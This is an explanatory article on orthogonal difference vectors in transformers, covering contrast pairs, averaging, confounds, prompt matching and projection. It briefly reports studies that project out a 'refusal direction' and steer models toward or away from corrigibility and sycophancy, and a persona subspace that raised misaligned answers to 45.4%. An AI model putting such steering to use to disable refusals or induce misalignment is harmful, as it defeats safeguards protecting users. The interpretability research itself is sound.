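# Orthogonal Difference Vectors: Reading What a Transformer Distinguishes Between Two Inputs

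## Hidden states, directions and contrasts

To get a difference vector, researchers run a neural network on two inputs, record its internal state each time, and subtract one state from the other. If the inputs differ in only one respect, such as a true sentence and a false one or a polite request and a rude one, the vector may hold whatever the network computes differently because of it. Researchers can make the vector orthogonal to another direction, such as one that tracks the topic of the text, by removing the part that lies along that direction. "Orthogonal difference vector" has no standard definition, and papers that use similar terms remove different things. The subtraction goes back to work on word vectors in 2013, but attempts to translate the resulting vector into plain words are more recent.

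### From text to hidden states

A transformer, the neural network architecture behind current large language models, works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. Svozil (2026) explains in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* that the number only marks a position in a table, so token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. Each position holds a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and the computation starts from that vector.

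The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feedforward network processes each position's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in early steering experiments, has 48 layers, and its residual stream is a list of 1,600 numbers at each position.

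A hidden state, or activation, is the value of that sum at one layer and one position. It is often written $h_{\ell,p}(x)$ for input $x$, layer $\ell$ and position $p$. Each hidden state belongs to one occurrence of a token. The word "bank" starts from the same row of the embedding table in "central bank" and "river bank", but the layers add different vectors to it, so the two hidden states differ. A difference vector is $h_{\ell,p}(x^+) - h_{\ell,p}(x^-)$, where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the two inputs of a contrast pair. Averaging these vectors over many pairs gives the mean difference.

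The output matrix comes after the last layer and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the last hidden state is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of token $y$ after text $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the last hidden state and $\gamma(y)$ is the token's row. Earlier hidden states and difference vectors have as many entries as each row, so a researcher can multiply either by the same matrix to see which tokens score highest, a method called the logit lens.

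### The geometry, in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, $h = (7, 1)$, and a direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ had length 1. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: $7 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 5$. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them. Here $h$ has length $\sqrt{50}$, about 7.07, so the cosine is about 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of $-1$ means they point in opposite ways.

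The projection of $h$ onto $u$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $u$. It equals the dot product times $u$, which is $(3, 4)$. Subtracting it from $h$ leaves $(4, -3)$. Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, and the dot product of this remainder with $u$ is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$. The remainder is the orthogonal component of $h$ with respect to $u$.

The same formulas hold in 1,600 dimensions, but intuition from low dimensions is less reliable there. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. Svozil notes that the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.025 for GPT-2-XL. A cosine near zero between two directions in a real model is therefore weak evidence that training has separated the properties they represent, since random vectors would give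 the same result.

If two directions are orthogonal, a hidden state's component along one contributes nothing to its dot product with the other. The properties the directions represent may still be correlated in the data, logically related, or linked by later computation in the network.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Whether a direction in this space corresponds to anything is an empirical question. The linear representation hypothesis is that some properties of the input correspond to directions, so that a hidden state's coordinate along such a direction tracks how strongly the input has the property. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one possible formal version, in which the hidden state is a sum $h = c_1 + \dots + c_n$, with one vector for each concept the state encodes. If this is right, subtraction is the obvious way to compare two inputs,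 because the vectors their hidden states share cancel.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every property the network uses has a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has known counterexamples. Researchers have found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in models that add them. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction captures it. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the property in question isn't one of those with a linear direction. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linear representation name the model, layer, property and dataset, to make the claim falsifiable.

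Probing results can depend heavily on which property the probe is trained to detect. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the hidden states of a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes on the same network trained to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99%. A researcher who tried only black against white might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

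Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, using a simplified mathematical model, that next-token prediction and gradient descent (the usual training procedure) together push concepts towards linear form. As Lee and colleagues point out, such proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Why this happens is still an open problem. Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, tend to be linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, do not. A property can also have a direction without being easy to read off. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear accessibility as separate assumptions.

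Subtracting one hidden state from another tests none of this, because the result is a vector whether or not the property in question has a direction.

### From word analogies to steering vectors

The first well-known difference vectors came from a simpler kind of model, in which each word has one fixed vector. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that pairs of words in the same relation tend to differ by roughly the same offset. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". They used these offsets to solve analogies. To complete "man is to woman as king is to…", they subtracted "man" from "king", added "woman", and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result, which was "queen". Their best vectors answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies correctly, while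 guessing would get a small fraction of 1%.

The result is a little weaker than it sounds. In a companion paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) mention that the search discards the words in the question, so the correct answer only has to be the nearest of the remaining words. Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy questions but scored below 30% on a larger benchmark.

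Three years later, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used offsets to measure gender associations in word vectors. They took the differences between the vectors of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". These differences are not parallel, partly because words have other uses ("man the station"), so the researchers computed the top principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation among the ten, and called it the gender direction. Even along the plain "she" minus "he" axis, the positions of occupations correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. For each word that ought to be neutral, they then subtracted the vector's projection onto the gender direction and rescaled the remaining orthogonal component to length 1.

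Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the idea to the inner layers of image classifiers, but without a subtraction. They collected images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Their concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They used it to measure how sensitive a prediction is to a concept, for example by finding the share of zebra images for which a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the "zebra" score. A random set of images also yields a concept vector, which is a problem for every later method too. They therefore retrained each vector, typically 500 times against new random images, and discarded concepts whose scores did not consistently differ from chance.

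A difference vector is the displacement between two hidden states, while a classifier's direction is a list of weights for scoring a hidden state. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of $d$ numbers at the same layer, but they may point in quite different directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that they respond differently to a change of units. If we double the first coordinate of every hidden state, the first entry of a difference vector doubles, but the classifier's first weight has to halve to keep its scores the same.

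In 2023 three groups of researchers applied contrasts to large language models. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the hidden states for one prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love". They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the hidden states while the model processed a new prompt. Adding a vector in this way to change what a model writes is called steering. Adding the vector for "weddings" minus a blank prompt at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

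Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, explicitly separated reading representations from controlling them. To find a direction for a concept, they put many different texts into a prompt template about how much of that concept the text contains, and recorded the hidden states. For a function such as honesty, they compared the hidden states from a prompt that requires it with those from a reference prompt that does not. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes the remaining step, which is to take differences between these states and compute their top principal component. The resulting vector served to monitor a concept such as honesty and to push the model towards it.

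In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs, a method they called contrastive activation addition. The prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the letter of the answer, a single token. One letter stands for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite. The vector is the mean difference in activations at the position of that letter, and they added it at every position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (for instance, consenting to a change in how the model speaks) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the average probability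 fell from 0.63 to 0.56 when they subtracted the vector, but also fell to 0.60 when they added it.

In their plots, the hidden states always separate by whether the letter was A or B, but they begin to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way up the layers. If the behaviour of interest appeared under "A" more often than under "B", the mean difference would partly be a vector for the letter A.

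### Changing behaviour and reading meaning

Most of the 2023 work tested what a vector did to the output rather than what it meant, and passing one test does not imply passing the other. Yao and colleagues give an example from research on refusal, in which Arditi and colleagues computed a mean difference and used it in two ways. They added it to hidden states at its original length and, separately, scaled it to length 1 and projected it out of the hidden states, so that only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked, though neither required a correct description of the vector. Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single "refusal direction", even though the first also depended on the vector's size.

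A description can also fail in the opposite way, by accurately describing information in the hidden state that the rest of the network never uses. Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation (the state contains the information) from representation use (the network uses it), and they stress that a probe can support only a claim of formation. To support a claim of use, a researcher has to intervene on the state and see the output change in the corresponding way. The experiment also has to control for the size of the intervention, because adding any large enough vector will disturb the output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as controls.

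The prompts are an unreliable guide to what a vector holds. Turner and colleagues tested a vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". In their example, the steered model continued a sentence about going up to a friend with text about a wedding. Both prompts mention weddings, so a researcher who labeled the vector from the contrast alone might have expected the topic to cancel, called the vector something like affirmation against denial, and missed its most visible effect.

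A researcher can also label a vector by using the model's own output matrix, by placing the vector inside a prompt and asking the model to describe it, or by training a second model to turn activations into text. Each of these methods will return words for almost any vector, including a random one. So for a given difference vector, we need to find out both what distinction it carries and how we would know.

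## What subtraction removes and what it leaves

### What cancels

For a contrast pair $x^+$ and $x^-$, we can write each hidden state as a sum of four parts:

$$h(x^+) = s + c^+ + e^+ + r^+$$

$$h(x^-) = s + c^- + e^- + r^-$$

The shared part $s$ is identical in both. The part $c$ depends on the property the researcher wants to isolate, $e$ depends on other systematic differences between the texts, such as length or format, and $r$ is a remainder peculiar to each text. Subtracting gives

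$$d = (c^+ - c^-) + (e^+ - e^-) + (r^+ - r^-)$$

so only $s$ disappears. Nothing in the arithmetic favours the intended distinction over the other two terms.

Any two vectors can be split this way, and a researcher can measure only the totals, not the separate parts. The split becomes an empirical claim when $c^+ - c^-$ is roughly the same for many different pairs, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

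Removing $s$ is worthwhile because $s$ is large. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) treats each word's activation as the sum of a component common to all words and one specific to that word. The common component dominates the cosine similarity between any two activations unless it is subtracted. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) reports the same problem when applying the logit lens to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, the hidden states for two quite different prompts both decoded to common words such as "not" and "more".

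Subtracting one hidden state from another cancels a component only if it has the same size in both. Two prompts can therefore have matching words without their meanings cancelling, as with Turner and colleagues' wedding vector. If a hidden state's coordinate along a wedding direction were 5 after one prompt and 3 after the other, the subtraction would leave 2.

Incidental differences are also easy to underestimate. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as ways in which two sets of prompts often differ by accident. Even a pair that differs in one word can differ in several properties. Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" and measured the difference along three directions, each itself a mean difference. The edibility direction, for example, was the average state for words like "steak" minus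 the average for words like "rock". At layer 20, the hot-dog difference had components of +21 along edibility, −20 along being a pet, and +15 along temperature.

Tuomi then moved the cold-dog state along each direction and measured what share of the probability on food and animal words went to food. Increasing edibility alone gave 0.03 and reducing petness alone gave 0.01, but doing both gave 0.98, almost as much as the full difference. Temperature had no effect, so although the prompts differ only in a temperature word, temperature was incidental to what the model predicted next. These directions overlap somewhat (Tuomi reports a cosine of 0.37), and the result comes from one pair in one model.

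### Three ways to build the vector

The simplest construction uses a single pair, as in Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate". Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made an "all caps" vector by subtracting Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. A single pair takes little work and can be matched very closely. However, everything peculiar to those two prompts stays in the vector, which is why Wang and colleagues describe the method as sensitive to prompt noise.

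A mean difference uses many pairs:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right)$$

For paired data, the average of the differences equals the average of the positive states minus the average of the negative ones. Pairing therefore does not change the final vector, but it lets researchers inspect each difference and throw out bad pairs before averaging. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts the single-pair and many-pair constructions and uses the many-pair one for its own vectors.

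Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) provide a typical example in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They paired ambiguous sentences with rewrites that resolve the ambiguity, put both sentences of each pair into the same prompt, took the difference at every layer, and averaged the differences. They did this separately for four kinds of ambiguity, including lexical (a word with two meanings) and syntactic (a sentence with two structures), since each kind might have its own direction. Steering with the vectors weakly shifted the models' judgments of whether a sentence was ambiguous. They do not claim to have found *the* representation of ambiguity. Rewrites that remove an ambiguity may also tend to be longer or more explicit, and the average would include any such tendency.

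Sometimes no matched counterpart exists. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common workaround, which is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour. This changes less than one might expect. If a fraction $p$ of the dataset shows the behaviour, with mean $\mu^+$, and the rest has mean $\mu^-$, then the overall mean is $p\mu^+ + (1-p)\mu^-$, and

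$$\mu^+ - \left(p\mu^+ + (1-p)\mu^-\right) = (1-p)(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

The vector points in the same direction as the ordinary mean difference but is shorter. The drawback is that the examples are no longer matched, so those with and without the behaviour may differ in many other ways.

The remaining construction takes one input and subtracts an average baseline. Lindsey used the prompt "Tell me about {word}." for each of 50 words, recorded the activation at the token just before the assistant's reply, and subtracted the mean activation for other words. In symbols,

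$$v(x) = h(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h(b_j)$$

where the $b_j$ are the $M$ baseline inputs. The average serves as an estimate of $s$. Because the prompts are identical apart from the word, the wording of the request cancels along with everything else the prompts share.

Wybitul and colleagues adopted this method, with 100 baseline words ranging from "gondola" to "knowledge", to keep the quirks of particular contrast prompts out of their vectors. They changed where they read the activation because they were interested in the earliest layers, where the model has not yet passed information about a word to later positions. They gave the model only the word and read the activation at the word itself.

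How much a baseline removes depends on how closely it resembles the target. Tuomi subtracted the mean of 100 English prose sentences of the same length from a hot-dog sentence. Food words then appeared only in the late layers, whereas with the hot/cold pair they appeared from layer 8. A baseline of arbitrary web text, including code and lists, gave a noisier result.

The constructions also differ in whether the vector is meaningful when its sign is reversed. Reversing "Love" minus "Hate" gives "Hate" minus "Love", which is just as meaningful. Reversing the baseline-subtracted vector for "gondola" gives the average of many words minus "gondola", which Lindsey notes has no obvious meaning.

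### What averaging removes

Suppose each pair's difference is $d_i = c + b + u_i$. Here $c$ is the intended difference, $b$ is a confound (an unwanted difference that all the pairs share), and $u_i$ is unrelated to the other pairs and zero on average. The mean over $N$ pairs is

$$\bar d = c + b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i.$$

If the $u_i$ are independent and have typical length $\sigma$, their dot products with each other average to zero. The expected squared length of the last term is then $N\sigma^2/N^2 = \sigma^2/N$, so its typical length is $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Averaging over four pairs halves the unrelated part, and averaging over a hundred reduces it to a tenth. The confound $b$ stays the same size for any $N$.

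Suppose, for illustration, that $c$ has length 10, $b$ has length 5, each $u_i$ has length 30, and all are at right angles to one another. With one pair, the cosine between the difference vector and the intended direction is 0.31. With 100 pairs it is 0.86. It can never exceed 0.89, because the difference vector approaches $c + b$ rather than $c$ as pairs are added. The larger dataset gives a more stable vector, and a researcher could easily mistake that stability for a sign that the vector contains only $c$.

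Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted a confound to test this. For ten concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark, they built one dataset with the natural mix of topics and another in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. They then subtracted the average of all the concepts' mean activations from each concept's own mean. With the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it was mostly a topic vector. Its steering score fell to 0.306, from 0.565 with the natural data. The datasets were the same size, so a shortage of examples can't explain the drop. When the researchers removed the topic direction by projection, the score rose to 0.583, which suggests that the vector still contained the concept.

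A confound can also come from how researchers sort the examples. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a task with two labels, entailment and contradiction, and vectors that contrast a model's successes with its failures. If most failures have the same label, the vector approximates the mean for entailment minus the mean for contradiction, and may simply push the model towards one answer. Using the first principal component of the differences instead of their mean didn't solve the problem, and accuracy on entailment cases dropped to 44.2%. Any method that extracts what the differences have in common will also extract the confound.

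One remedy is to vary the confound. If half the pairs contain $+b$ and the other half $-b$, it cancels exactly, even when $N$ is small. In contrastive activation addition, for example, researchers can cancel the difference between the letters A and B by putting the target behaviour under each letter equally often. This works only for confounds that researchers have thought of.

The $\sqrt N$ rule also assumes that the pairs are independent, and rewording the same prompt a hundred times does not produce a hundred independent pairs. Wang and colleagues accounted for this when they automated pair construction. Their prompts give clues to a word, as in a guessing game. For a vector from "treasury" to "bank", the "bank" prompt might give the clues "money, finance, teller, account" and the "treasury" prompt "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same area of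 meaning.

For each pair of words, they generated 500 pairs of clue lists with GPT-4o and removed those that gave away the answer, differed in length by more than two tokens, or failed a second check by GPT-4o. They also removed lists that a simple classifier could not tell apart using the model's hidden states, and merged near-duplicates. About 130 pairs remained. On a scale from 0 to 2, the resulting vectors scored 1.28 at steering sentences that already suggested the target word, compared with 0.43 for vectors made by subtracting the words' input embeddings. Hidden states from the middle layers therefore work better than input embeddings, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filters.

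### Matching the prompts

Tuomi used Phi-2 to test how much small mismatches between two prompts matter. The experiments led to three rules: the prompts should share several words before the contrast, they should have the same token at the position where the hidden state is read, and in some cases the model should predict the same next token for both.

The rule about shared opening words comes from the hot-dog pair. Tuomi used as a reference the layer-20 difference between the two prompts when both began with "My grandmother said that". Without those words, "The hot dog was" minus "The cold dog was" had a cosine of 0.85 with the reference, an angle of about 32 degrees. When Tuomi then changed "The" to "the" in the second prompt only, the cosine fell to 0.64, or about 50 degrees, and the best-ranked food word dropped from rank 3 to rank 12.

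A capital letter has this much influence because of its position. The first token of a text has an unusually large hidden state in many transformers. In Phi-2 at layer 8 its length was 941, while other tokens had lengths of about 45. The mismatched difference is exactly the sum of two others:

$$h(\text{The hot}) - h(\text{the cold}) = \left[h(\text{The hot}) - h(\text{The cold})\right] + \left[h(\text{The cold}) - h(\text{the cold})\right]$$

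The last bracket contains only the change in capitalization. Tuomi measured the equivalent change for the hot-dog prompt and found a vector that gave meaningless tokens. Its length was about 40, compared with about 68 for the food contrast. Tuomi expects any mismatch on the first token to do the same damage, though the experiment tested only capitalization. The food words had recovered in all versions by layer 24, so the damage was confined to the middle of the network.

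To test the effect of the token at the reading position, Tuomi used the sentence "I spent the whole afternoon reading the novel and found it extremely boring". Variants replaced "reading the novel" with "watching the lecture", "boring" with "dull", or both. Tuomi always aimed to read the difference between novel and lecture at the last word. When both sentences ended in the same word, the difference gave words like "literary" and "novels" on one side and "seminar" and "lectures" on the other.

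When one sentence ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", the layer-1 difference had a length of about 30, compared with 3 to 5 for the matched pairs. Word endings such as "-ly" and "-ers" topped the list, and the novel and the lecture appeared only in layers 30 to 32. "Boring" and "dull" mean almost the same thing, so the length of a difference vector is a poor guide to how much two inputs differ in meaning.

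The rule about the next token addresses a different problem. A hidden state contains the model's prediction for the next token, but it may also contain information that later positions will pick up through attention. With the logit lens, the prediction tends to hide this other information. Tuomi therefore chose two prompts for which the model predicts the same next token, so that the prediction becomes part of $s$.

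The model predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", so subtracting their hidden states at "Japan" removes that shared prediction. At layer 28, the difference gave place words such as "location" and "city" on one side and money words such as "currencies" and "denomination" on the other. One token later, at "is", the predictions differ, and the difference gave "Tokyo, London, Paris" against "yen, dollar, yuan". The difference therefore reflects the relation (capital or currency) at "Japan" and the answer at "is". With France in place of Japan, the money side was similar but the capital side was noisier. Tuomi did not report an intervention for this contrast, so it is evidence that the hidden state contains the relation, but not that the model uses it from there.

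Tuomi also recommends using prompts with equal numbers of tokens, because the way Phi-2 encodes each token's position can affect the difference. One experiment broke this rule by comparing real inventors with fictional ones whose names were up to seven tokens longer. Tuomi repeated it using names with equal numbers of tokens, and the words it produced supported the same conclusion. Tuomi still treats the lengths of the difference vectors from the first version as only suggestive.

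Tuomi published the most illustrative cases from several hundred readings, so they show how badly a mismatch can distort a difference vector, but not how often it does.

### Averaging over several baselines

If no single counterpart isolates the property, a researcher can use several. To isolate edibility, Tuomi suggests comparing "hot dog" with "angry dog", "small dog" and "pet dog", then averaging the three differences. Edibility differs in all three comparisons, while anger, size and being a pet each appear in only one. This is a compromise between a single pair and a general baseline, because the sentence frame still cancels.

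The average of these differences is $h(\text{hot dog})$ minus the mean of the three baseline states. Anger is in one of the three baselines, so a third of it remains. With $N$ baselines whose traits are unrelated, the combined leftovers shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt N$, as before. But the hot-dog state is in every difference, so averaging doesn't reduce its quirks. If the word "hot" contributes some heat to the state, all of that heat remains, because the baselines have no heat to subtract. Lindsey's word vectors have the same limitation. Only new examples of the property itself, such as other foods, would average out the quirks of "hot dog".

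Tuomi compared five differences at the word "dog", between "hot dog" and a cold, angry, old, pet or stray dog. All five contain the same hot-dog state, so we should expect their pairwise cosines to be fairly high. The expected cosine would be 0.5 if the baselines were unrelated to each other and to the target, and all had equal length after removal of the shared part. The measured cosines were 0.72 to 0.84, which Tuomi takes as evidence of a stable direction. They are higher than 0.5, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with zero would suggest.

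Averaging over several baselines helped where a single pair was too noisy. In a different model, Pythia-1.4B, averaging over five baselines raised the highest-ranked food word at "dog" from rank 17 to rank 3. Tuomi tried the method on six cases and does not know how many baselines are enough in general.

### Reading identical text under two prompts

A stricter design removes differences in the text itself. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied how a model represents the kind of person who is speaking. With the usual approach of comparing a reckless answer with a cautious one, the difference vector would also reflect the answers' different wording.

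Nadaf instead had the model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, write a single answer to each question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). The model then processed that answer twice, once under a system prompt describing a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance, and once under a system prompt describing a writer who gives cautious and helpful guidance. Nadaf used a hash of the token numbers to confirm that the answer was the same in both runs, then averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens in each run and subtracted one average from the other.

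This satisfies Tuomi's rule about the current token at every position in the answer, but not the rule about the predicted token. The next word in the text is the same in both runs, but the model may predict different words for a reckless writer than for a cautious one, and those predictions are part of the hidden state.

Nadaf also acknowledges that the two system prompts still differ in content and length. Nadaf matched the lengths of the persona descriptions and recorded the remaining gap between the full prompts, but did not claim to have removed its influence. Nadaf also notes that attention can carry information from the system prompt into the answer's hidden states, so some of the difference might reflect words like "reckless" earlier in the text rather than a broader idea of a reckless person.

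Style was another possible confound. To test for it, Nadaf built style and topic contrasts in the same way, for instance with system prompts that asked for formal or casual writing. For each kind of contrast, Nadaf combined the difference vectors from medicine, finance, sports and code into a small subspace. The persona subspace had an overlap of 0.182 with the style subspace and 0.097 with the topic subspace, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). Random subspaces would have an overlap of about 0.0016. Most of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace, but the persona contrast has a stylistic part, even though both runs read the same words.

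Nadaf also warns that a difference in what the model has been told is not the same as a difference in what it will do. In separate experiments, adding the persona subspace to the original model's hidden states raised the share of broadly misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. These experiments are the evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, and they cover only one model.

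### The choice of contrast

All of these designs work by moving something into the shared part, where it cancels. The researcher decides what goes there, so what a contrast reveals is, in Tuomi's words, "chosen, not discovered".

Tuomi connects this to contrastive explanation, an idea developed by the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton. On their account, to explain why something happened is to explain why it happened rather than some particular alternative, and a different alternative calls for a different explanation. Here, the input $x^-$ is the alternative. Subtracting "The currency of Japan" from "The capital of Japan" cancels the country and leaves the relation. Subtracting "The capital of France" instead should cancel the relation and leave the country. Both vectors start from the same hidden state, and neither describes all of it. A label such as "the capital vector" is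 therefore incomplete unless it specifies which input was subtracted.

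## Making a difference vector orthogonal

If a difference vector contains something unwanted, researchers can design a better contrast, or they can keep the vector and subtract the unwanted part. For a difference vector $d$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, the orthogonal component is

$$d_\perp = d - (d\cdot u)\,u.$$

The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $d$. Projecting out $u$ therefore removes a fraction of the squared length equal to the squared cosine between $d$ and $u$. This is 1% for a cosine of 0.1 and 81% for a cosine of 0.9.

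The formula works for any $u$, but the meaning of the result depends on where $u$ comes from. Researchers can take $u$ from one of the inputs, from neutral text or from another concept. They can also split $d$ into several directions, which need not be orthogonal.

### Removing the direction of one input

Suppose a researcher wants to know what input A adds to input B, and makes the difference orthogonal to B's hidden state:

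$$d_\perp = d - \frac{d\cdot h_B}{h_B\cdot h_B}\,h_B.$$

The fraction accounts for $h_B$ not having length 1. If $h_A = (5,2,1)$ and $h_B = (4,0,0)$, then $d = (1,2,1)$. The part of $d$ along $h_B$ is $(1,0,0)$, and subtracting it from $d$ leaves $(0,2,1)$.

In this case, subtracting $h_B$ first does not affect the result. Since $h_B$ has no component orthogonal to itself, projecting $h_A$ directly also gives $(0,2,1)$. This is the part of A's state orthogonal to B's state, and it omits the difference between A's 5 units and B's 4 in the first coordinate. If that coordinate tracked weddings, the researcher would have removed the evidence that A is more about weddings than B.

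The order of the inputs also matters more than it does for an ordinary difference vector, where swapping A and B only reverses the sign. Making $d$ orthogonal to $h_A$ instead of $h_B$ gives about $(-0.67, 1.33, 0.67)$, which is 24 degrees away from $(0,2,1)$.

A researcher can use a common mean $m$ in place of $h_B$. This makes sense if both states contain a large shared component, but in slightly different amounts, so that subtraction leaves some of it behind. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two states, then

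$$d\cdot m = \tfrac12\left(\lVert h_A\rVert^2 - \lVert h_B\rVert^2\right),$$

so the projection changes nothing unless the two states have different lengths. A mean over many other texts doesn't have this property, and the result then depends on which texts the researcher chose.

### Removing a neutral subspace

Unwanted content may span more than one direction. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) removed a whole subspace from the emotion vectors they found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They averaged the hidden states within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted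 the mean across emotions.

Things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected how strongly a text activated the emotion vectors. The researchers therefore recorded hidden states on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their principal components. They kept enough components to account for 50% of the variance and projected them out of every vector.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, write this step as

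$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k,$$

where $u_e$ is the vector for emotion $e$ before the projection and $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the neutral components. Principal components are orthogonal to each other and have length 1, so the sum removes each part exactly once. With overlapping directions, such as those for several related concepts, the same sum would subtract the shared part more than once.

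Subtracting a mean from every emotion vector preserves the differences between them, whereas projection removes any difference along the neutral components. The assumption is that whatever varies most in neutral text, such as topic or format, has nothing to do with emotion. But principal components are ranked only by variance. If neutral texts vary a lot in formality, and informality is part of how the model represents anger, the projection also removes some of the anger vector.

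Sofroniew and colleagues found that the step reduced fluctuations from token to token, but their qualitative findings also held without it. They think their vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of stories still matters after the projection. They reconstructed the method from its description, since the original code was not public, and applied it to two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral ones. In both models, the first principal component of the emotion vectors tracked how positive or negative people rate each emotion, as in Claude.

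The second component was supposed to track arousal, or how agitated or calm an emotion is. Its correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma when Gemma wrote the stories, but at only 0.17 and 0.21 when Apertus wrote them. Gemma's stories may contain more cues about arousal. The study did not compare vectors with and without the projection, so we can't tell from it how much the neutral subspace contributed.

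### Removing another concept

A researcher who knows what the unwanted part is can remove only its direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a gender direction from word vectors, and Xenos and colleagues removed the direction of a topic they had planted in their data.

Suppose $d = (1,0)$ and the unwanted concept has the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is 0.6, so the remainder is

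$$(1,0) - 0.6\,(0.6,0.8) = (0.64,-0.48).$$

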